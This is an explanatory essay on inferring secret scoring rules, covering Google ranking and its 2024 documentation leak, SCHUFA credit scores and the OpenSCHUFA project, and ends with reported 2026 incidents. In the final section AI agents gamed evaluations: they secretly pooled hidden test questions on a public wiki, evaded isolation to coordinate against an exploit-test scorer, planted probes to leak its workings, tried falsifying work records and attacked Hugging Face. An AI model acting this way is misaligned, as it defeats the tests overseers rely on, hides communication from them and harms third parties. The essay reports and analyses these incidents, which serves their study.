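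If the firm in the author-box test waits 70 days for ranks to settle instead of one week, the variance from unrelated movement is ten times as large, at 70, so the firm needs about 1,100 pages per group instead of 110. It can also run only five such tests a year on the same pages, one after another.

If the firm doesn't wait, its result depends on which response each page got. If a quarter of the pages show the effect with the wrong sign on the day it checks, the firm needs about four times as many pages, as with the lender that reversed a quarter of its decisions. If half show the wrong sign, the average effect is zero and the firm can't detect it with any number of pages.

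Testing more pages may not help, because the patent allows Google to choose one response for a whole site, or for a set of pages with the same author or design. A thousand test pages on one site would then count as little more than one observation, so the firm would need pages on many separate sites.

Waiting defeats the basic version of the method, because the page eventually reaches its true rank. A firm that keeps dated records and can persuade clients to leave a page alone for three months loses time and some precision. An anxious owner working alone is more likely to undo a change that would have helped. The method can therefore also penalize honest owners for improving their pages.

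It isn't clear that Google has ever used the patented method. The Search Engine Journal article, by a practitioner, claims that every SEO professional has experienced it at some point, but ranks also respond slowly for ordinary reasons. In the antitrust trial, Google vice president Pandu Nayak testified about Navboost, a system that adjusts rankings using 13 months of clicks. If Navboost weighs every month equally, then one month after a page starts to satisfy its visitors, only about 8% of its click record will come from the better period. An SEO firm would see a delay much like the one in the patent, even if Google were not trying to trick anyone.

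### Updates that ended profitable tricks

Google has also changed the criterion, making what firms had learned worthless. Kim recalled that "content farms" paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. A thousand articles cost $500, so the farms could profit even if each article attracted very few readers. In response, Google set up a page quality team about 17 years before the call, and in 2011 released Panda, an update aimed at low-quality sites.

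Panda puzzled SEO firms, who couldn't tell whether it judged pages or sites, or why a site that had improved didn't recover until Google refreshed the system. King (2024), in *Secrets from the Algorithm*, offers an explanation based on a Google patent. Mike King, who runs the SEO agency iPullRank, thinks Panda adjusted scores by a factor computed for a whole group of pages:

M = IL / RQ

IL is the number of independent links to the group, and RQ is the number of past searches that refer to it, such as searches for its name. The group could be a site, a subdomain or a directory. If King is right, a firm that improved only one page of a site would have seen no effect from Panda, however many times it repeated the test. He can't show that Google used exactly this formula.

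In 2012 Google released Penguin, which targeted links that site owners had bought or arranged to raise their rank. Later that year it announced that a domain name that exactly matched a search query would raise a site's rank less than before. Names bought for this reason, such as mens-luxury-watches.com, became less valuable even though the sites themselves had not changed.

Such an update also makes the firm's older records misleading. Google often penalizes a whole site, so the owner can lose everything she gained from the trick all at once.

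### The 2024 leak as an answer key

SEO firms rarely find out whether they inferred a signal correctly. They got a partial answer by accident in 2024, when internal documentation for Google's search systems was in a public code repository from March 27 to May 7. Erfan Azimi, an SEO practitioner, showed it to Fishkin, who asked King to help analyze it. Both published their findings on May 27.

The documentation describes 2,596 modules and the 14,014 attributes, or pieces of data, that they store. Some early readers doubted that it concerned search ranking. One, quoted by Search Engine Journal, thought it documented a product for outside customers. Two former Google employees told Fishkin that it looked genuine, and Google soon confirmed that it was. But a spokesperson quoted in MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context* warned against assumptions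 based on "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information".

King set the documentation beside what Google's staff had said in public:

| What many practitioners believed | What Google staff had said | What the documentation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Google scores the authority of whole sites | It has no such score | An attribute called siteAuthority, which feeds a quality system |
| Clicks affect rankings | Using clicks directly in ranking would be a mistake | Counts of good clicks, bad clicks and "last longest" clicks |
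| Google holds back new sites in a "sandbox" | There is no sandbox | An attribute, hostAge, for sandboxing "fresh spam" |
| Google uses data from its Chrome browser | It doesn't use Chrome data for ranking | A count of Chrome views for each site |
| Page titles have an ideal length | Practitioners made this up | No measure of title length |

The firms' best result concerns clicks. About ten years before the documentation appeared, Fishkin had concluded from outside Google that clicks affect ranking, which was roughly right. Gary Illyes, a Google analyst, dismissed his theories about clicks as "generally made up crap". In 2023 Nayak revealed under oath that Google had Navboost, a system that uses clicks in ranking, and the documentation later added detail.

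The practitioners' theory of the sandbox is less well supported. Many thought that Google held back new sites in general, but the description of hostAge mentions only new spam. On site authority, Illyes may have meant only that Google doesn't use Domain Authority, a score that Fishkin created at Moz to estimate how well a site can rank. King considers this reading and thinks the distinction helped Google's staff avoid the question. He first calls some of the statements lies, then says they were probably meant to mislead spammers. The denials also misled honest site owners and discredited people who had measured a real effect.

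Practitioners were wrong about other things, or at least found no support for them in the documentation. Fishkin expected links to feature more prominently there than they do. King found no mention of the "disavow" tool, which site owners use to ask Google to ignore bad links, though Google may store that data elsewhere. He had also doubted that large or bold text still mattered, but then found that Google records the average font size of words. The industry may have abandoned a trick that still worked, or Google may record font size without using it to rank pages.

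The leaked documentation lists 14,014 attributes, so a practitioner can find something in it that resembles almost any theory. To measure how good the industry's inferences were, someone would have to list its theories before looking at the documentation, then count those that matched nothing. King and Fishkin, who had only a weekend to work and held theories of their own, didn't do this.

### A list of features is not a list of weights

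Fishkin warned readers not to treat an attribute's presence in the leaked documentation as proof that Google uses it in ranking. Some attributes may be used only for tests, and others may no longer be used, although the documentation marks some as obsolete. ProMarket compares the leak to a list of ingredients without the recipe.

A firm with a complete list of ranking attributes still has to find out what each one does. If it tested all 14,014 attributes one by one at the 5% significance level, about 700 would appear to affect ranking even if none did. The list does help the firm choose what to test first, which reduces the number of results it needs.

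Interactions between systems make the tests harder to interpret. King describes "twiddlers", functions that reorder results after the main ranking. A twiddler could, for example, allow only three blog posts on a page of results. A fourth post might then improve a lot and still not appear, and its owner would conclude that the improvement was worthless.

People with access to much more evidence also seem to disagree about what matters most. Fishkin concludes that Navboost and searchers' intentions are probably the most powerful factor. He cites a 2019 email in which a Google vice president wrote that Navboost alone probably did more for clicks than the rest of the ranking. But a system built from clicks should do well when Google measures success by clicks. A court ruling in the antitrust case, which PPC Land reported in 2025, found that most of Google's quality signal comes from the web page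 itself, and that PageRank, Google's original measure of links, is one component. Both claims can be true because quality and Navboost are separate parts of the score. Neither shows how much a particular site would gain from more clicks or better pages.

Kim told the lawyers that the leaked documents don't reveal the curves and thresholds, but that Google's data probably would. He thought competitors could easily work out the main parts of the score from records of queries, clicks and the pages shown. He had a reason to stress this, since Google was fighting demands to share such data, but the claim is still plausible. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, the ruling found that Google uses data about its users at every stage of search. SEO firms can't see this data.

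### Getting cited in AI-generated answers

The leaked documentation doesn't mention AI Overviews, the answers that Google now writes with a language model and places above many results. Firms have begun to sell "generative engine optimization", which aims to get a client's page cited in these answers. The feedback is still public but noisier, because the same question can produce a different answer each time. To reliably detect that a rewrite has raised a page's citation rate from 30% to 40%, a firm needs about 350 answers from before the rewrite and 350 from after it, which software can collect in an afternoon.

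Early research made the rewrites look valuable. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a question and several web sources, rewrote one of the sources, and measured how much of the answer drew on it. Adding quotations, statistics or citations worked best, raising a source's visibility by up to 40%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old SEO trick, did little.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on more kinds of questions, including requests for product recommendations, and found most of them largely ineffective. Many made a source less prominent. Moving a source higher in the material the model receives, as traditional SEO tries to do, helped much more. These laboratory results don't show how many visitors a paying client would gain.

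Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the competing sources used a method, which the earlier work had not done. The gains shrank as more sources adopted it, because an answer can cite only a limited number of sources. If a firm discovers a good rewrite and sells it to every hotel in a city, each hotel will therefore have a smaller advantage than the first buyer initially had.

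## Credit scores, score-improvement firms and the OpenSCHUFA project

In 2018, about 3,000 people in Germany gave copies of their credit reports to two nonprofit organizations that wanted to work out a secret scoring formula. The nonprofits wanted to find out whether the formula treated people fairly and publish the answer, whereas SEO firms and tax preparers study hidden criteria to get better results for paying clients. Credit scoring also has commercial intermediaries, some of which help borrowers become better risks, while others have sold them better scores without making them better risks.

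### What a credit score predicts

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to pay what she owes. The best-known American score, from FICO, predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years. In Germany the dominant scoring company is SCHUFA. It stores data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv). Banks, landlords, phone companies and online shops use its scores.

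FICO publishes approximate weights for five categories of credit data: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%). It doesn't publish how many points each fact within a category is worth. A borrower therefore knows that her card debt counts, but not whether paying off $500 would raise her score by five points or 50.

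SCHUFA used to reveal less about how it calculated scores. *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the old formula drew on 250 criteria and that SCHUFA kept the calculation a trade secret. But SCHUFA did describe the kinds of data behind its older scores, such as past payment defaults and use of credit.

### Simulators and rapid rescoring

Many American banks and credit websites offer a score simulator. A customer enters a change, such as paying off $2,000 of card debt, and the simulator applies a scoring formula to an altered copy of her credit file. A site that has licensed the formula doesn't have to infer it. The estimate can still mislead her, because lenders use several formulas, each in several versions, and other entries in her file may change before she applies for a loan.

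A score simulator lets people test changes to their profile without hurting their real score. Suppose a formula adds up points for 12 criteria, each with five possible levels. There are about 244 million combinations, but someone who changes one criterion at a time can work out every point value relative to a starting profile with 49 queries. The simulator's owner can prevent this by rounding the results or by covering only part of the formula. SCHUFA introduced its own simulator in 2022, and Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) judged it superficial.

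Rapid rescoring, a service that American mortgage lenders arrange, updates a borrower's actual credit score. Suppose a borrower has 733 points and needs 740 for a cheaper loan. She pays down a credit card, but the card company reports balances only about once a month. Her lender can send proof of the payment to the credit bureaus, which update her file within days. The lender can then order a new score.

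Rescoring mainly speeds up feedback. But a broker who orders many rescores also sees two scores for the same person, a few days apart, often with one known change in between. This is much cleaner evidence of that change's effect than comparing two different borrowers. If the gain from paying down a card varies between clients with a standard deviation of 15 points, records from 36 clients are enough to estimate the average gain to within about five points.

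A borrower who follows the broker's advice and keeps her balance low has less debt to fall behind on, so she isn't gaming the score. She is gaming it if she borrows the money back as soon as the mortgage closes, because then she has changed only what the lender measured.

### Renting a place on a stranger's card

In the 2000s, American firms began selling longer credit histories, which seem hard to fake because nobody can backdate an account. A cardholder in the United States can add an authorized user, who may use the card but doesn't have to pay the bill. Spouses do this for each other, and parents for their children. The account's history then usually appears in the user's own credit file. The firms paid people with old, well-kept cards to add strangers as authorized users, and charged the strangers for being added. The strangers normally never got the card.

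Suppose a buyer has a single card, one year old, with a $900 balance and a $1,000 limit. The firm adds her to a 15-year-old card with no balance and a $19,000 limit. This raises the average age of her accounts from one year to eight and cuts the share of her available credit in use from 90% to 4.5%, without making her any more likely to repay a loan.

Score-improvement firms got most of what they needed from FICO's published categories, so they had little reason to pool feedback. Their business does give some support to the argument for secrecy.

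In 2007 FICO, then called Fair Isaac, announced that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. This would have ended the trade in rented accounts, but it would also have erased the credit history of many spouses and young adults who honestly shared a family card. US equal-credit rules also require lenders that consider credit history to include accounts that spouses share. In 2008 the company reversed itself and said FICO 08 would count authorized-user accounts but reduce the benefit from those that looked rented.

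Most honest users probably lost little under the revised plan, though the original would have hurt them a lot. But FICO didn't publish how the formula identifies a rented account. If it misclassifies a grandmother's card as rented, her grandson can't tell, and outsiders can't count how often this happens. Many mortgage lenders also kept using older versions of the score for years, and under those versions a rented account could still help a borrower.

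### Three thousand donated reports

Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, launched the German project OpenSCHUFA in early 2018 and paid for it through crowdfunding. Germans had a right to see the data SCHUFA held on them, and the project helped them ask for it. They could then upload the main table of SCHUFA's report and answer voluntary questions about themselves. The questions listed in AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* included age, gender, country of birth, income, postcode, recent moves and missed payments. The organizers wanted these answers to test the score for discrimination.

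These reports gave far more informative feedback than a refused loan or a tax audit. They showed donors their scores to two decimal places and much of the data behind them.

Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA and just over 3,000 donated reports, so about nine in ten people who requested their data did not donate it. Data journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the donated reports. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* says they used roughly 2,000 reports, though the title of *Der Spiegel*'s account of the method includes the figure 2,800.

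They found four things:

- Some people had poor scores although SCHUFA had nothing negative on file about them.
- SCHUFA scored people it knew very little about. For almost a quarter of the donors it held at most three pieces of information.
- Age, gender and frequent moves seemed to affect the score, and young men often did worse.
- Different versions of a score could disagree about the same person, in one case by up to 10%.

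The last finding is the most secure because both versions rated the same person, so differences between donors can't explain the gap. Some of SCHUFA's customers were still buying the older version, so someone could get a worse result just because her bank hadn't switched.

The first finding shows less than the organizers claimed. Open Knowledge Foundation argued that the procedure is broken if people without debts or defaults get bad scores. But a score is a forecast for a group. If SCHUFA gives 1,000 people with clean records a 90% chance of paying and 100 of them later default, the score was right, even though it will seem unfair to the other 900. To show that the scores were wrong, the analysts would have needed to know who later paid, which a credit report from a single day doesn't show.

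### Why the formula stayed secret

*Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), an article in the trade magazine *bank und markt*, gave as the project's first result that "the formula has not been cracked." It attributed this to the small sample and repeated SCHUFA's calculation that the data donors made up only 0.0042% of the people on file.

That percentage is a poor argument, because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the population it covers. The percentage works out to about 2,800 people, and a random sample of that size would estimate any proportion of the population to within two percentage points. If the score had been a simple weighted sum of 250 facts printed in the report, about 250 reports would have been enough to work out the weights, as in the tax audit example.

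The real score was harder to reconstruct. SCHUFA says it assigns people to statistical groups whose data looked similar in the past, but the reports didn't show how it formed these groups. A report with three entries also gives no information about most of the 250 criteria. Many of the facts are correlated, too. Young people have short credit histories, so a low score for a 22-year-old could come from his age, his short history, or both. The organizers admitted they couldn't tell whether SCHUFA counted such factors separately or in combination.

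The donors were also not typical. The organizers conceded that they came mostly from certain social circles, and *bank und markt* suspected that many had joined because they were unhappy with their scores. One person with a clean record and a poor score proves that such people exist, but a sample like this can't show how common they are.

Open Knowledge Foundation had planned to correct the bias by appealing to groups that were missing from the data. But in May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, a law meant to strengthen people's control over their data. SCHUFA then began to put much less information in the reports it sent out. The organizers couldn't use the new reports, so the law cut off the project's supply of data for the time being.

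### The case for keeping the formula secret

SCHUFA had objected to the project from the start. *Wer die Scoreformel offenlegen will, leistet Vorschub für Missbrauch und Betrug* (bank und markt, 2018) reprints a statement in which the company suggested that only people hoping to manipulate their scores would want the details of the formula, and argued that honest consumers would lose out. SCHUFA also feared that competitors in countries with weaker data protection would copy its methods, and pointed out that a foundation linked to one of its German rivals helped to fund AlgorithmWatch.

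Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted much of this reasoning in 2014. According to *bank und markt*, it held that the formula was a trade secret, and that the public also had an interest in secrecy because the score would predict less well if the formula were published.

SCHUFA's warning about privacy was also partly justified. OpenSCHUFA had to collect a lot of personal data to show how SCHUFA used it. A credit report lists a person's accounts, cards and loans, which a fraudster could use. OpenSCHUFA asked donors for the table without personal details, but a postcode, an age and a number of children can together identify someone.

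A regulator can examine a formula without publishing it. In the University of Oldenburg's interview *Kenne kein anderes Land mit so strengem Datenschutz*, Taeger defends the system and says that the data protection authorities know the secret formula and have had it checked. Such a review would spare consumers from donating their data and reveal nothing to people trying to manipulate their scores. Open Knowledge Foundation replied to this kind of argument that SCHUFA itself paid for the expert reports that were supposed to review it. The value of a confidential review depends on how independent the reviewers are, and outsiders can judge that only if they see some of the results.

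### What the European court required

SCHUFA next faced legal pressure over who makes the lending decision. A bank could attribute a loan refusal to SCHUFA's score, while SCHUFA could say it only supplied a number. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the bank relies heavily on it. Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that such decisions are allowed only under certain exceptions and with safeguards, including a right to human review.

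A second ruling, in February 2025, specified what an explanation must contain. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), an article on a German advice site, summarizes the ruling. A company must describe the procedure it actually used in terms the person can follow, and a complicated formula alone is not enough. Showing the person how different data would have changed the result can help. A company may not refuse simply by citing trade secrets. If it claims some of the information is protected, a court or data protection authority must weigh both sides' interests.

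Such an explanation gives one applicant roughly what a credit consultant could learn by comparing two similar clients. Anyone who collected several thousand of these explanations would have much better evidence about the formula than OpenSCHUFA had. The ruling therefore makes scoring formulas harder to keep secret, even though it doesn't require any company to publish them.

German courts disagreed about who could demand an explanation of a SCHUFA score. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and in 2025 a court in Dresden ordered it to disclose how it weighted the main factors. The Federal Court of Justice overturned those judgments on October 21, 2026. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs must first show that the scores had harmed them. But if SCHUFA sent a score to a company that turned the person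 down soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason, though SCHUFA may rebut this. The judges also found SCHUFA's 2023 explanations inadequate.

### A score that people can add up themselves

By then SCHUFA had published a new score, on March 17, 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria instead of about 250. SCHUFA says that consumers can add up the points themselves and that, for the first time, they see the same score as the companies.

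Huertas gives the points for one criterion. Someone with no payment problems on file gets 264. Someone who has just settled one gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. If a problem is still unresolved, SCHUFA calculates no score. A person who has just settled a debt can therefore work out, without a consultant, that waiting two years will gain her 52 points and still leave her 112 points behind someone with a clean record.

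SCHUFA has also changed some rules that lowered scores for sensible behavior. Credit inquiries made up 40% of the old score for banks, and SCHUFA says it has cut this to around 20%. Several inquiries within 28 days now count as one, so borrowers who compare offers no longer lose points for each inquiry.

Even after publication, sources disagree about whether the consumer's age is one of the score's 12 criteria. Huertas lists it, whereas Biallo (2026), a consumer finance guide, reports that SCHUFA says age isn't included.

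It also hasn't ended complaints. The vzbv report collects cases that consumer advice centers recorded between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts had a score of 695. Others objected that they lost points for moving house or changing providers to save money, and some felt forced to fit their decisions to the score. How common such cases are is unclear from the report, because the centers recorded only the most striking ones.

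These complaints also show what gaming a published score might look like. If old credit cards earn points, a person can improve her score by keeping a card she doesn't need, without becoming more reliable. But she has to keep it for years and can do little to speed this up. Payment history is harder to game, because the simplest way to keep a clean record is to pay. Publishing a score built mostly from such criteria should harm it less than SCHUFA argued in 2018.

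Nobody has yet shown how much accuracy the new score loses when people know its rules. SCHUFA says that tests by its customers confirmed the score's accuracy. Those customers could try it from April 2025, almost a year before the public launch, and a bank that wants to adopt it has to compare it with the old score on past customers, as banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database* explains. Those past customers weren't trying to collect points under the new rules. To inform the dispute about secrecy, a test would have to measure how well the score predicts among people who applied after reading the rules.

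### Inference, law or public pressure

OpenSCHUFA never managed to infer the formula, and the secrecy ended mainly because of legal pressure. SCHUFA calls its reform voluntary, but Huertas notes that commentators thought the European rulings had made greater openness practically unavoidable. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, lists the European court among the reasons for the change, along with a draft German law and criticism of SCHUFA as a black box.

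Public pressure had some effect before the first ruling. BIIA, a trade association citing the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, says that SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began opening up its procedures soon after she took office, about five years before the new score. The 2022 simulator also came before the ruling. OpenSCHUFA was part of the public pressure, and within days of its first results the justice minister called on SCHUFA to be more transparent. But consumer groups had been complaining for years, so it isn't possible to say how much the donated reports added to the pressure.

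A new German law on credit scoring that takes effect on November 20, 2026 covers some of the factors the donated reports had pointed to. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), it bans using age, gender, names, address data and bank account transactions in credit scores. It is still unclear whether the length of time someone has lived at an address counts as address data. *Bank und markt* had defended using such factors in 2018, arguing that young men in Germany do get into debt trouble more often. The ban may make scores slightly less predictive, but it keeps people from being judged by their age or sex.

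Reuters reports that the law also requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not the score has harmed anyone. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, however, the lawyer Hubrig (2026) expects courts to keep requiring a decision that depended on the score. She argues that SCHUFA has become more transparent only when courts or scandals forced it to.

SCHUFA's old scores are still in use. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of companies use the new one. SCHUFA expects that share to reach 50% by the end of 2026 and is giving the rest until the end of 2028 to switch. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026) reports that SCHUFA will add the most heavily weighted criteria to its free reports on the old scores, which still won't reveal the full formula.

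In July 2026, reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA also kept an archive of millions of outdated records, which it used to develop its scoring models. SCHUFA said it needed the records for that purpose, and in October it agreed to tell people what the archive held about them. Until then, according to Hubrig, people who asked SCHUFA for their data learned nothing about these records, so collecting more donated reports could not have revealed them.

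## AI agents that pooled hidden questions and guesses about a scorer

OpenSCHUFA needed crowdfunding, a website and a public appeal to collect 3,000 credit reports. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI twice pooled their feedback without anyone asking them to. In May and June, they shared the questions from a timed research task. In July, about 1,200 agents spent five days sharing what they knew or believed about the program that would decide whether they passed a hacking test.

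The agents being measured acted together as their own intermediary, without a separate firm or organizer. In both cases they got around restrictions that should have kept them from communicating, and in July some also experimented with falsifying the records of their work.

### Five questions, four of them hidden

Independent researchers found the agents' posts in late August, mostly on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language programming site that anyone could edit. They counted about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. TechSpot reports 14,666 edits and 3,103 names in the published dataset. The number of names is only a rough guide to the number of agents, since one agent could use several.

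The researchers inferred the task from the posts. Each agent had to look up facts on the web in several rounds, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question, then a break, then very little time for each later question. The time limits in the table are examples from the posts.

| Stage | Time allowed | An agent on its own | An agent with another's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 15 min 44 s | Works on the first question | Can start on all five |
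| Break | 43 min 30 s | Guesses what may come next | Looks up the remaining answers |
| Each later question | 65 s | Sees the question for the first time | Gives an answer it has prepared |

For example, after a question about tobacco use in the United States in 1990, the next question might change the year, the country or the habit. An agent working alone had to spend the break gathering material for all of these possibilities.

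But many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that found its second question on the wiki at the start didn't have to infer anything and could spend up to 59 minutes on that question instead of 65 seconds. Like the makers of the computerized GRE, OpenAI reused questions that earlier examinees could pass on.

If there were 1,000 different series of questions, and each agent got one at random and posted all of it afterwards, a new agent would have a 63% chance of finding its own series after 1,000 reports and a 95% chance after 3,000. The real number of series isn't public, and many agents probably posted only part of what they saw. But without other agents' reports, an agent had no chance of seeing later questions in advance, because each one appeared only when the 65 seconds began.

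The agents also shared material that wasn't secret, including links to useful sources and part of a large dataset on American colleges. An agent that already has the right table can answer many possible questions within 65 seconds, so not knowing which one is coming matters less.

According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, agents made test edits on another wiki on May 11 and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on May 24. Activity surged on June 16, and they made about 13,000 edits in a week. It stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2. The researchers quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) say the drop came a day after OpenAI found out, probably because it intervened.

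### What the posts leave open

Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company acknowledged that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". It considered this a case of misalignment (an AI system failing to follow human intentions) similar to others it had disclosed, and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. The statement didn't describe the task.

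Knowledge of the task therefore comes from people outside OpenAI who could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning. They don't know whether OpenAI was training the agents or testing them. Willison wonders whether training had taught later agents which wiki to look for, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

No one has published the agents' scores either. The posts show that agents asked for answers and pooled results, but not how often a shared answer was right or reached another agent in time. Every agent that copied a wrong answer from the wiki could have lost a point.

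It is also unclear how far the activity spread. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that one investigator counted 18 further sites and the group that found the wiki counted 23. Reuters couldn't verify each claim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes most such finds as a handful of posts, many of them unconfirmed.

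Agents can leave notes on a shared site without pooling what they know. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that agents probably belonging to OpenAI had used its platforms to take notes about their tasks. The foundation saw no sign that these notes had led to coordination.

### 1,200 agents and one scorer

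The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can use one particular flaw to break into a program. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the system it is attacking. A scorer then determines whether the agent has passed. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another.

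The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs, by accident, can't be broken into with the intended flaw. An agent given one of these programs could pass only by getting around the scorer. On July 8, one such agent asked for ideas in a post that others could see.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how the resulting message board grew:

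| Time | Agents posting | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 | 1,953 |
| End of July 13 | About 1,200 | More than 70,000, including files |

The board grew partly because news of it spread. OpenAI also launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of them found it.

Wijk and colleagues used software to sort about 63,000 messages by purpose and found that 59% shared information or ideas, 30% were questions or requests, and only 11% reported results, though the distinction between information and results is unclear. The agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files, including notes and programs, so later agents could build on earlier work. If they had exchanged only opinions, they would have resembled the players who take a majority vote, who gain far less than players who pool their full records.

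In the first hours, the agents cooperated mostly on solving the tasks in the intended way. By July 10, most of their messages were about ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI acknowledges in a heading of its report on the incident that communications between agents are "not inherently problematic", though they can create risk.

On July 11 the search for information became an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, but the attack did little to help them do so. If the agents had found the scorer's code on someone else's server, they would have stolen it rather than inferred the criterion from feedback, so the attack provides little evidence about how fast pooling can uncover a criterion.

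### Three investigators and a million entries

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI. Unlike the people who found the wiki posts, they could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. They also had 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files.

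Nobody could read all this in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading. They were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught them making errors and uncritically adopting the views of the agents they were reading about. The researchers warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents on the board coordinated. The total number of messages is therefore more reliable evidence than the accounts of who organized what.

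OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, which left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, complains that OpenAI also kept the wiki incident out of the investigation. OpenAI's own report, published on the same day, covers more of what came before and after, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the three investigators didn't check its claims.

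OpenAI could also remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the companies for access, so they have to weigh how hard they can press them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether their report would discourage companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by its substance.

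The biggest gap in measuring the effect of pooling is the lack of a comparison group. Wijk and colleagues looked only at agents that had used the board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Without the pass rates of similar agents that never found it, nobody can say how much the board helped.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so it could run far longer. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. Unlike someone relying on what a human examinee remembers, the new agent had its predecessor's full notes and could continue the same work.

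The newcomer then began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received an assignment that could be traced to the newcomer.

The newcomer noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". Duplication slows any pool, as it did when the coaching company's examinees kept bringing back the same questions. An agent can reduce duplication by telling one group to study the scorer and another to study something else, if they do as it asks.

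Agents often named an owner for each shared job and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another from interfering. When one owner fell silent, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then did the job itself. The owner later came back and thanked it. But another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none objected. Some agents also overwrote others' work.

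### Giving up a result to inform the rest

An agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others what the scorer had done. One agent proposed that those about to submit should leave something behind that would send information to the board while the scorer ran. An agent that did this wouldn't benefit, because it would already have stopped, and it could fail its task if what it left behind malfunctioned.

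These were probes, and some of the agents that made them risked the only result they would ever get. Kaplan's employees also took a test to gather information, but they were paid to do it and presumably didn't need a GRE score.

The first attempts, on July 9, caused several false alarms when agents set off their own signals and had to apologize. A few agents then got a genuine signal through, but it showed only that some program had read the flag. The investigators found no successful attempt on July 10. Early on July 11, one agent, using suggestions and files from a dozen or more others, sent back the beginning of the exact command that started the scorer. Later agents could use this to aim their probes better.

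The agent that had proposed the method decided against using it and removed its probe minutes before submitting. It was already more than 90% sure that the board contained correct instructions for producing the flag, and it put the risk of spoiling its own result at more than 10%.

Other agents judged that they had less to lose. Some tried to recruit agents that had little budget left or thought the scorer would fail them anyway. If an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and a probe that destroys this chance would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, the group would lose 0.05 passes and gain three on average. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine what came of its experiment.

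The marking scheme may have encouraged this. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two coauthors found that an agent caught cheating got the same failing mark as one that admitted it couldn't do the task. An agent with an impossible task therefore scored no worse if it tried to cheat and was caught.

A failed probe could also help the other agents. One agent reported that its computing environment had restarted for no known reason, and another volunteered to test whether it could cause such a restart on purpose. The volunteer lost its run and never reported back. Within minutes the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

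### What a lone agent couldn't find out

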